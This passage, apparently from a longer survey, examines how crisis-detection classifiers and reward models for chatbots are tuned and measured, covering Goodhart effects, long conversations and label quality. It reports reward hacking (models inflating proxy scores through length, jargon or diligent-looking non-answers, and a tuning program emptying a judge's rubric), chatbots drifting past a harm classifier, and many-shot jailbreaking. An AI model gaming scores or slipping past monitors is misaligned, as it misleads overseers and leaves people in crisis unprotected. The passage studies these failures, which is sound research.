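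They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. They measured how far the responses had moved from the original model's with a quantity called KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

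*best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)*

*reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)*

Here α reflects the early improvement and β the later loss, and their values differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The proxy score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labelled pairs reduced the loss.

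Noise alone would not explain the fall. If true quality and noise are independent, follow normal curves and average zero, then

*expected true quality = proxy score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)*

The fraction is always positive, so a response with a higher proxy score is still better on average. Regressional Goodhart of this kind makes the proxy score too high, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore mainly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart, where optimisation produced responses unlike any the proxy had learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

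Later experiments found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions by scoring its answers against a written checklist. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose as its answers grew longer and gained citations and legal jargon. On 320 held-out questions, 141 of its answers changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

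The fall is not inevitable, though. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against several proxies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, yet the gold score levelled off and never dropped more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute this to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty works much like stopping training early, so the plateau may be the part of the curve before the fall.

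An average can also hide a collapse in one ability. One proxy in that study gave higher scores to responses that looked diligent. A model trained against it stopped answering plain factual questions and explained how to look up the answer instead. Its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a faulty proxy doesn't always produce a rise and fall. A proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising against it does no harm.

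### Fixed messages and moving messages

A chatbot in training writes new responses, including some of a kind that the reward model scores wrongly. This weakens the comparison with tuning a classifier, where the prompt or threshold changes but the labelled messages stay the same in every round.

The errors that tuning can exploit therefore come mainly from the sample. Gao and colleagues mention this case: overfitting is a special form of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples. More labelled crises from the same source make this proxy more accurate, and with enough of them the problem largely disappears. Scoring more responses with a faulty reward model, by contrast, leaves its faults in place. (Wrong labels or a badly chosen metric would also survive a larger sample, but that would be a fault in the target and not an effect of tuning.)

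The comparison fits much better if a company trains its chatbot against a classifier that looks for harmful replies. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 replies are harmful and the classifier catches 900 of them. The company then trains the chatbot to avoid flagged replies, which removes 95% of the harmful replies that the classifier can detect and none of the others. That leaves 45 detectable harmful replies and 100 undetectable ones, so recall has dropped from 0.90 to 0.31. The classifier hasn't changed and the chatbot is much safer, but the classifier now misses most of the harmful replies that remain. If training also makes undetectable harmful replies more common, as would be expected with over-optimisation, the chatbot could become less safe while the number of flags keeps falling.

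Milder selection can have a similar effect. *SAGE* (2026) describes a mental health chatbot for which a program revised the prompt over eight cycles to bring more users back the next day. An automated pipeline checked the replies for safety violations, and clinical experts reviewed every new prompt before release. Detected violations stayed at or below 0.04% of messages. This is reassuring about the violations the pipeline can detect. But if the pipeline's results also influence which prompts are kept, a low count becomes weaker evidence about the violations it misses, and the clinicians' review matters more.

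Tuning can also change what users write. If a lower threshold leads to more banners and more alerts to relatives, some people may say less about how they feel. Recall would then fall because of how the company responds to flags, even if the threshold was right for the earlier messages. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant describes this possibility in theory but provides no data on people in crisis. Even if the disputed claim that Adam Raine disguised his intentions were true, one person's messages couldn't show that tuning changed how users write.

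### When every accepted change looks like a gain

Hu and Tang describe a way for tuning to do real damage without any moving messages. Suppose that every rewrite in an automatic tuning loop lowers true performance by the same amount m, and that the program draws fresh labelled examples for each round. The program then accepts a rewrite with probability

*p = probability that (shared error + e × Z) is greater than m*

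Here the shared error affects all the rewrites equally, e is the standard deviation of each rewrite's separate error, and Z is the largest of a set of standard normal draws, one per rewrite. Performance falls by m × p per round on average, but the log shows only improvements because the program rejects any rewrite whose measured gain isn't positive.

For example, if each of four rewrites lowers recall by 2 percentage points and changes the verdict on a tenth of the crises, and half of the error variance is shared, then p is about 0.62 with 50 crises per round. After 20 rounds, the log would show about 12 improvements, while true recall would have fallen from 0.80 to about 0.55. With 500 crises per round, p is 0.21 and recall would fall by about 8 points over the same 20 rounds. With 5,000, the program would almost never accept a rewrite.

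Hu and Tang classify this as regressional Goodhart. This is consistent with the finding that noise can't make true quality fall, because that finding applies to candidates compared with one another, whereas a tuning program compares them with the prompt it already has. When every candidate is worse than the current prompt, picking the best-looking one still makes the classifier worse.

Real tuning only partly meets these conditions. Most rewrites after the first round are indeed harmful, and their average effect was a loss of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting. Hu and Tang also simulated single decisions about whether to accept a rewrite, using fresh examples. With 16 examples, the program accepted a rewrite 44% of the time, and 58% of the accepted rewrites were harmful. The average decision, including those to keep the old prompt, lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. With 128 examples,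 the average decision raised it by 0.50 points.

Most programs, however, reuse the same examples in every round, and this may protect them. A prompt accepted partly by luck keeps its inflated score, which later rewrites have to beat. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. In a small experiment on sorting questions by type, with three runs for each method, drawing fresh examples raised the number of accepted rewrites from 16 to 33, but the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Lock-in can also block real improvements, and Hu and Tang did not isolate its effect.

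Whole tuning runs have not shown a reliable decline in accuracy. In the exploratory runs on bank customers' messages, tuning with 16 examples lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 5.4 points, but there were only three runs and the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). In the eight pre-registered runs, the average loss was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four runs lost accuracy. PACE, an earlier study of prompt tuning with small models, also reported a decline.

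One later result is weak evidence to the contrary. When a larger model wrote the rewrites for the same task, accuracy fell by 2.3 points with 16 examples (standard error 1.1) and rose by 1.6 points with 256, with five runs for each. So small tuning sets could still cause modest real losses on tasks where few rewrites help.

### Six rounds of work on one judge

In September 2026, a report from commercial practice described an attempt to improve an LLM judge by rewriting its instructions. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, had a judge rate the quality of code in 54 software directories on a scale from 1 to 5. He compared its ratings with reference ratings over six rounds:

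| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Upper limit on scores for one type of memory fault | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to check its reasoning step by step | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Upper limit on scores for a second type of fault | 23 | 0.72 |
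| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 28 | 0.57 |

The second to fifth rounds changed the rubric and brought no improvement. The only improvement came in the last round, which changed the order of the output but not the wording of the rubric. Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore advice in a rubric but not a rule about which part of its answer comes first.

The evidence here for a real decline is weak. Exact matches fell by two directories between the first and fifth rounds, but the standard error of a score of 25 out of 54 is almost four. The rise to 28 could also be partly luck. Each result comes from a single run. Human engineers supplied only 15 of the 54 reference ratings, and a model tuned to agree with them supplied the other 39. Judging code is also very different from recognising a suicidal message.

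An earlier prototype of the same tuning loop did produce a clearly worse judge. The program that rewrote the prompt replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote loose prose without ratings, and the scoring software recorded each missing rating as a 3. Because the human ratings were mostly near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program chose the empty prompt. A human audit caught the mistake.

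Crisis detection could fail in the same way. If the software counts an unreadable answer as "harmless", a judge that never gives a readable answer will still have very high accuracy, because danger is rare. More labelled examples from the same source wouldn't help, because the fault is in the scoring software. A developer who checked recall would notice the problem at once, because recall would be zero.

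### Evidence from text classifiers and safety classifiers

The accuracy of text classifiers usually seems to level off with longer tuning. *From Errors to Rules* compared 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 rounds of prompt tuning on eight datasets. Average test accuracy stayed between 85.2% and 85.5%, and no result differed significantly from the one at 10 rounds. However, *SAGE* found that on one benchmark for AI agents, validation accuracy fell sharply in later rounds while training accuracy kept rising. The prompt with the best validation score still did best on the final test, so keeping that earlier prompt avoided the loss.

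Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, looked at what happened to individual examples. The validation score rose in 12 of their tuning runs. Accuracy on new examples rose in nine of those runs and fell in three. In one of the three, the task was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law, with a yes-or-no answer. Validation accuracy rose by 12 points while test accuracy fell by 2, from 35 correct answers out of 49 to 34.

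A net loss of one answer could easily be due to chance, but the new prompt changed 17 answers, fixing eight errors and introducing nine. A new prompt for a crisis classifier could similarly catch eight more messages about giving away possessions and miss eight about stockpiled pills that the old prompt caught. Recall would stay the same, so that figure alone would not reveal that the classifier had become worse for the people who sent the messages about pills.

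Studies of safety and content classifiers report improvement more often than decline. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), further training on a labelled collection raised the F1 scores of all five safety classifiers tested. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.60 before training and from 0.65 to 0.81 after. In *Promptimizer* (2025), 16 people built personal filters for online comments, and average test scores were higher on all four measures after three rounds of revision. Neither result rules out overtuning. The first study compares classifiers before and after training, so it can't show whether they were better at some point in between. In the second, three rounds may be too few for a decline to appear.

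No published study appears to have tuned a suicide or self-harm classifier over many rounds and measured its recall after each one on crisis messages kept out of the tuning. The evidence that tuning damages such classifiers therefore comes from other tasks, where the losses were mostly small, did not recur or came from faulty scoring software. The large and repeated declines occurred in chatbots trained against a scorer, so a company that uses its harm classifier to train its chatbot has more reason to expect such a decline than a company that only adjusts a threshold or a prompt.

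## The view that long conversations, not tuning, cause the failures

An untuned classifier can also fail on real conversations. Developers mostly test crisis detection on short messages that state the danger openly, while people may talk to a chatbot for hours and reveal a crisis gradually or in passing. Researchers who stress this difference expect most of the shortfall to come from the shift gap between held-out examples and live conversations. If they are right, more careful tuning on the same short examples would not help much.

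Danger can be hard to detect in a long conversation because it builds up slowly, the user only hints at it, or unrelated talk surrounds it. A user might mention insomnia, then isolation, then feeling like a burden, without any one message being alarming. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article on chatbots and mental health, argues that risk often accumulates in this way, whereas most safety tests score the end of a scripted exchange of one or a few turns. OpenAI explains ChatGPT's lapses in long conversations by saying that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", according to WTTW's *Study Says AI Chatbots Need to Fix Suicide Response* (2025).

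### The same statements at different depths

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) measured how the preceding conversation affects detection in a preregistered study, *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They took 400 clinician-validated statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, and inserted them into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones at depths of 0 to 200 preceding turns. Then 49 language models and eight clinicians answered the same yes-or-no question of whether a statement showed suicidal ideation.

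F1 fell with depth in every model family. Larger and newer models did better but also declined. A score measured on isolated messages is therefore too optimistic for long conversations, even with the best models. The problem is probably worse for companies that scan every conversation with a small, cheap model. The clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 at both depth 0 and depth 200, but eight of the nine proprietary models beat them at depth 200, so the decline doesn't mean that people would do the job better.

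Kalinich and colleagues also tested twelve of the top models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The changes in F1 depended on the content of the earlier turns as well as on length, and the largest drop came in adversarial conversations. A company therefore can't predict a classifier's accuracy from the turn count alone, and capping the length of conversations would solve only part of the problem.

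Repeating the instructions helped a lot in ordinary conversations. In the therapy transcripts, it raised F1 by a median of 0.12 and recovered 89% of the loss. It helped less in transcripts built for many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the context with examples of a chatbot going along with harmful requests. There the median gain was 0.08, or 38% of the loss. (Dividing the median gain by the median share recovered suggests original losses of very roughly 0.13 and 0.21.) Most of the decline in therapy transcripts thus seems to occur because the instructions have less effect after a long stretch of text, which is easy to fix, and not because the models can't recognise suicidal language.

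The statements came from the same pool at every depth, so neither luck in choosing a prompt nor wrong labels can explain the decline. The study shows that accuracy can fall without any tuning, but not that tuning is harmless. A prompt chosen for its score on short messages might lose accuracy faster than an untuned one, and researchers would have to compare both at several depths to find out. The study also covers only part of the argument about long conversations. An inserted statement is the same at turn 200 as at turn 0, so the experiment tests whether other talk obscures a sign of danger, not whether a model can add up many small signs.

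*LongGuard* (2026) examines the same problem in guard models, which are classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and are trained mostly on short text. Its test places harmful text in inputs of about 250 to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In one version, the rest of the input is harmless filler, so the harmful share shrinks as the input grows. In the other, the harmful text repeats, so its share stays the same. If detection fails only with the filler, the cause is dilution. If it fails in both versions, the cause is length itself. Fixes that required no retraining restored detection on long inputs across five benchmarks but added some overhead.

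### When danger emerges over several turns

Hints are harder to detect than open statements. In *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026), three open-source mental health chatbots provided crisis resources for 85% to 92% of 50 direct prompts about suicide. All three failed in some conversations where a simulated patient disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. A search program steered the patient towards conversations that led to failures, so the 15 failures of this kind show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test of six major chatbots in 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, which clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. The chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or unfolded slowly.

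Both tests judged the chatbots' replies. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) tested detection directly in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, using a benchmark called CRADLE-Dialogue. They used GPT-5 to turn Reddit posts into 600 dialogues of about 15 turns each, and randomly varied whether the crisis became explicit early, midway or late. Four mental health professionals then labelled the turns, marking the first ambiguous sign of a crisis as an "alert" and the turn where its type (such as self-harm or domestic violence) became clear as a "confirm". The model being tested labelled one user message at a time, given the dialogue so far and its own earlier labels.

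The table shows F1 in percent, pooled over all labels.

| Model | Correct label at the exact turn | Correct label anywhere in the dialogue | Anywhere, "confirm" labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 56.9 | 70.1 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1 | 68.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.9 | 67.0 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 63.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained further on dialogues | 51.3 | 68.9 | 76.0 |

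The models were much better at recognising that a dialogue contained a crisis than at finding the turn where it emerged. They had the most trouble with early signs. The open model gpt-oss-120b, for example, labelled 127 of the 237 alert turns as no crisis. When one user announced being 100 days clean, the clinicians marked an alert for a past crisis, but all six models in the published examples missed it. Other models flagged too many turns, and Qwen2.5-72B flagged almost a quarter of those with no crisis label.

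The first column makes the problem look worse than it is for most companies. A model that raises the right alert one turn late is scored as having both a miss and a false alarm, although a reviewer would hardly notice the delay. The clinicians also often disagreed about the turns, and their agreement before they settled the final labels was between 0.51 and 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the dialogues are all about the same length, the benchmark can't show whether accuracy falls as conversations get longer.

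CRADLE-Dialogue also provides some evidence against the view that short training examples cause the failures. Two models further trained only on single Reddit posts, not dialogues, improved at finding the exact turn. Llama 3.3 70B went from 41.7 to 45.6 and Qwen2.5-72B from 33.0 to 40.3. Training on dialogues raised Qwen3-32B by 7.6 points, similar to the gain for Qwen2.5-72B. The base models differ, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but adapting a classifier to short texts evidently didn't make it worse on conversations.

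In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers they built for this task at Sword Health, a digital health company. They worked with psychologists to define three categories for a user's message: safe, risk of self-harm, and risk of harm to others. The safe category includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma without current risk, and metaphors such as drowning in work. A past suicide attempt counts as self-harm risk if the user links it to present suicidal thoughts, so the right label often depends on earlier turns.

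To create the test set, ten psychologists played patients in chats with a therapy model, and three others labelled each user message based on the conversation up to that point. The set has 67 conversations and 1,134 user messages. Only 3.7% of the messages, about 42, are unsafe, but a quarter of the conversations contain at least one. Farinhas and colleagues compared classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

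| Classifier | AUROC | Share of safe messages flagged at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 0.795 | 82.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.740 | 71.3% |

At 90% recall, just over half of MindGuard's flags on this test set would be correct, compared with about a third for Llama Guard 3 8B. That is a useful gain for reviewers, although 42 unsafe messages are too few for precise estimates. But a general-purpose classifier not trained for therapy still ranked messages well in conversations averaging 17 user turns, so moderate length doesn't make every classifier fail.

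The choice of model can matter more than the form of the conversation. Llama Guard 3 1B, the weakest model in the table, also did poorly on human-written conversations in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), where its AUROC was 0.695, compared with about 1.0 on synthetic ones. Another guard model, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.997 on the same human-written set.

### What the classifier receives

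Developers must decide how much of a conversation to give the classifier. In an invented example, a man writes at turn 20 that his family would be better off without him. At turn 90 he asks for help finding a new home for his dog, and at turn 150 he asks how to cancel his phone contract by Friday. The last message is worrying only when read with the other two.

| Input to the classifier | What it contains at turn 150 | What the classifier can miss |
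|---|---|---|
| Latest message | The phone contract | Anything that depends on earlier turns |
| Sliding window of 20 turns | The phone contract and recent talk | Signs from before the window |
| Whole conversation | All three messages | A few brief signs among a lot of other text |
| Running summary and latest message | The phone contract and whatever the summary kept | Signs that the summary left out |

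Giving the classifier the whole conversation each time takes much more computation than giving it only the latest user turn. If a user writes 100 of the first 200 turns and the classifier processes everything so far each time, it processes 10,000 turns in total instead of 100, unless the software stores and reuses earlier calculations. Including the whole conversation also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the decline that Kalinich and colleagues found shows that a model can receive the decisive sentence and still give the wrong answer.

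A small experiment suggests that the arrangement of the text matters as well as the amount. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao on eight five-turn sequences they had written, in which a user's suicide risk rises (*Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*). The chatbots urged suitable real-world help in time in 10 of 24 cases when they received only the latest message, and in 12 of 24 when they received the same messages in a normal conversation. They did so in 21 of 24 when a single prompt contained all the user's messages so far, without the chatbot's replies, and an instruction to consider everything.

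A developer could easily prepare a classifier's input in the same way. However, of the three chatbots, Doubao accounted for most of the gap between the gathered prompt and the normal conversation, while ChatGPT did slightly better in the normal conversation. The gathered prompt also changed several things at once, so the added instruction may have helped as much as removing the replies. In four further sequences about severe distress without suicidal intent, the chatbots wrongly identified suicide risk in 13 of 60 responses to gathered prompts, compared with 7 of 60 responses to single messages. The conversations were also only five turns long, far shorter than one of two hundred turns.

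Sona, a mental health chatbot, combines two of the designs in the table. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes its classifier, a language model that evaluates the complete transcript after each conversation ends and so can't raise an alert while the user is still talking. The model also receives up to five summaries of earlier conversations, but these can't trigger an alert without supporting evidence in the current one. This rule prevents repeated alerts about an old crisis, but it also means the model may miss weak signs of danger spread over several conversations.

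OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", which carry information from one conversation to the next. These are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. They help ChatGPT decide how to reply, but a classifier could use such notes to decide whether to raise a flag.

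OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to earlier warning signs, and tested the updates on difficult simulated cases. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting values, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% of responses or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. These ratings cover only the summaries that were written, so they don't measure how often the system failed to write one when it should have, which is how this kind of design is most likely to miss someone.

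### One threshold for every depth

A threshold that suits short conversations can be wrong for long ones, even if the classifier receives all the relevant text. Suppose, in an invented example, that ten dangerous messages get these scores at depth 0:

*0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71, 0.55*

With a threshold of 0.70, the classifier flags nine of the ten harmful messages, so recall is 0.90. If the same messages come after 200 turns of other conversation and every score falls by 0.10, only five are still above 0.70, and recall drops to 0.50. The threshold was a good one for the messages in the tuning set, so the drop isn't due to the developer's bad luck or carelessness.

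Overall recall can hide most of this loss. If four fifths of the labelled crises are at depth 0 and the rest are at depth 200, overall recall is 0.82.

Lowering the threshold to 0.60 at depth 200 would bring recall back to 0.90. The effect on false alarms depends on whether harmless messages' scores also fall with depth. If they fall by 0.10 too, the lower threshold causes no more false alarms than 0.70 did at depth 0. But if they stay the same, and 10 out of 1,000 harmless messages score above 0.70 while 40 score above 0.60, false alarms will quadruple.

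AUROC would reveal only the second problem. It depends on the order of the scores, which doesn't change if they all fall by the same amount. A classifier with a single fixed threshold can therefore have an excellent AUROC at every depth and still miss half the crises at depth 200. The MindGuard results don't rule this out. Farinhas and colleagues calculated false alarms at whichever threshold gave 90% recall on the test set itself, so their figures don't show how much recall a threshold chosen on other conversations would achieve.

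Setting a separate threshold for each range of depths brings back the problem of small samples. If a developer divides 50 labelled crises evenly among five ranges, each range has only ten, and the worst-case margin for measured recall grows from 0.19 to 0.43 by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Depth may also be a poor guide to the right threshold, because the content of the earlier turns matters so much. For an LLM judge without a threshold, repeating the instructions near the end of the input is the more practical remedy.

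### Recognising distress without acting on it

Better detection helps only if the system then responds well, and some evidence suggests that the response is often weaker than the detection. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, tested 25 models on 718 clinician-written conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation came with a list of things a good reply should do. Among replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis, 35.3% missed at least one specified step for connecting the user with help. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

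The summary line of TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) put this more starkly, describing chatbots as good at spotting distress but frequently failing to refer users to resources. But when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete cases, they found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. If that sample is typical, only about 2% of the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis offered no route at all. Most of the incomplete cases gave advice that was too generic or left out a step.

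The objection is still a serious one, because the median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognition but only 46.0% of the criteria for calming the situation. It applies mainly to systems in which the chatbot itself must help. If flags go to trained reviewers, a vague reply from the chatbot does less damage and detection matters more. Detection also remained the main problem for some models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which met only 20.2% of the recognition criteria.

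*DistressBench* can't show what happens in long conversations, because 416 of its 419 multi-turn conversations have exactly three user messages. Models scored lower on multi-turn conversations (68.5%) than on single messages (74.2%), but the multi-turn cases may have been harder. Rein and colleagues tried to track the decline turn by turn but withdrew the result because their clinicians agreed on the turn-level labels barely more often than chance.

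Other recent tests suggest that the best models now handle many multi-turn crises well. In *K-Bench* (2026), leading models scored above 95 for their handling of risk across 200 multi-turn cases, though weaker ones varied widely. But Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations and found most models too willing to help with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Measuring how often such requests come from people in danger would require audits of real conversations, such as the 20,000 in *Beyond Simulations*.

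*DistressBench* reports a failure that conversation length can't explain. A model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, which Rein and colleagues attribute to a safety filter. It returned nothing in 34.2% of the conversations about escalating agitation but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Nearly all of these conversations had three user messages or fewer, so the filter was reacting to the wrong signal from the start.

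## The view that the labels and the metric are the wrong target

On this view, the labels and the metric are the wrong target, so better tuning only brings the classifier closer to that target. A developer could avoid every problem described so far, with plentiful, recent labelled examples from long real conversations and a score confirmed on a held-out set, and the classifier could still miss many people in danger. A label reflects a reader's interpretation of the text, which may differ from what the writer was about to do. The metric may also penalise a missed crisis hardly more than a false alarm.

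### Danger that doesn't show in the text

Most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked, according to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026). A chat log from such a person may contain no warning sign. An expert would then label it harmless, a classifier that did the same would be scored as correct, and measured recall would not change.

*K-Bench* cites research in which clinicians who had met the patients predicted later suicide attempts better than chance, but with low sensitivity and low precision. The benchmark therefore tests whether a chatbot recognises and responds to the risk a person expresses, without trying to predict what that person will do. This is a sensible goal for a harm classifier too, because a company can act only on what people write. With that goal, though, some of the label gap will remain however careful the labellers are.

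Simulated users offer a rough check on labels, because their designers decide the level of danger in advance. Bentley, Belli and colleagues used them in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* while validating VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots. Language models played users with one of four assigned levels of suicide risk, and clinicians rated the risk after reading the conversations. Their rating matched the assigned level in 149 of 208 cases and was lower in 53 of the other 59. The clinicians may have overlooked signs, or the simulated users may not have expressed the risk they were assigned. Either way, labels based on the text understated the intended danger in about a quarter of cases.

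### How far experts agree

That validation mainly aimed to find out how closely VERA-MH's automated ratings of a chatbot's behaviour match clinicians' ratings. The researchers first had to check whether clinicians agree with one another. Three of six clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, above the minimum of 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues had set. All three clinicians gave the same rating about 75% of the time, and any two of them differed about 17% of the time. In the most common disagreement, which was also the most extreme, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". This happened in 63 of the 229 differing pairs.

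LLM judges given the same instructions agreed with the clinicians' majority about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.77 to 0.82), but they missed 15% to 23% of the 106 ratings where the majority saw a high potential for harm. A judge can therefore have a good agreement score and still have fairly poor recall on the worst cases.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide were desirable. Like the VERA-MH ratings, these judgements are about the chatbot's behaviour, not whether the user was in danger, so clinicians might agree more or less often about danger.

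We can estimate what such agreement means for a classifier's score. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each expert is right with probability a, independently of the others. Then

*agreement between two experts = a² + (1 − a)²*

Experts who agree with each other 71% to 77% of the time would each be right about 82% to 87% of the time. A perfect classifier scored against one expert's labels would then have a measured accuracy of only 82% to 87%. Tuning could raise that figure only by teaching the classifier to copy that expert's mistakes.

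Label errors do more damage when danger is rare. If 150 of 100,000 conversations are dangerous and labellers are right 99% of the time about both kinds, they will correctly mark about 149 dangerous conversations but also mark about 1,000 harmless ones as dangerous. A perfect classifier would flag only 149 of those roughly 1,150 conversations, so its measured recall would be about 13%. Real labellers probably make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, but a single careless reading of random traffic is still a poor basis for tuning.

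### Labels from other models

Because experts are expensive, developers often use language models to label data. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, gave three models the same instructions for labelling 3,000 chatbot messages in simulated conversations. One label marked whether the conversation contained a crisis that a human should review. Claude applied it to 16.2% of the messages, Gemini to 12.0% and GPT-5.4-mini to 10.7%. A developer who used Claude to label a tuning set would get about 50% more crisis labels than one who used GPT-5.4-mini.

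Keeman and Keeman see this as one of the few questions on which the models reliably agree, since they disagreed on only 6.8% of the messages. But most messages contain no crisis, which makes agreement easy. The published totals imply that at least one model flagged around 500 messages, and that the models disagreed on about two fifths of these.

A psychologist who had helped design the test also rated 173 of the messages and flagged 12. Claude flagged 25 of the 173 but missed 2 of the psychologist's 12. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 14 and Gemini 17, and each missed 3. Keeman and Keeman regard over-flagging as the safe direction for a screening tool to err in. But the extra flags did not prevent misses, and if the psychologist was right, each model overlooked between a sixth and a quarter of the crises. (With 12 cases and one expert, these shares are very rough.)

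Models can also learn from labels that other models produced. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from the group behind CRADLE-Dialogue, used clinicians' labels for the test but model votes for training. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled 4,287 Reddit posts, and the majority decided. The researchers dropped the 106 posts on which all three models disagreed, which were probably among the hardest. Voting made sense because the majority beat every individual model on the clinicians' test set. However, it gave exactly the right set of labels for only 84.5% of the test posts, so perhaps 15% of the training posts have labelling errors.

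Further training on these labels made the larger models more cautious. The table shows the changes in percentage points for models trained on the majority labels. Average recall gives each type of crisis equal weight, however rare it is.

| Model | Change in overall F1 | Change in overall recall | Change in average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +2.4 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.9 | +0.9 | −3.4 |
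| Qwen2.5-72B | +1.6 | −2.6 | −3.5 |

A developer who looked only at F1 would conclude that all three models had improved. Byun and colleagues attribute the lower recall to stricter labels and too few examples of rare crises in the training data.

A psychologist also rechecked 131 of the 600 test labels, choosing those that differed from the answers of GPT and Claude. This finds mistakes efficiently but misses any that the clinicians and the models share. Correcting only the disagreements can also raise the models' scores but rarely lower them.

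### A flag says little about severity

Even an accurate yes-or-no label may leave out what a company needs to know. Someone who wishes not to exist needs a different response from someone who has chosen a night and has the pills. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) argues that moderation services detect suicidal content but don't measure how severe the risk is.

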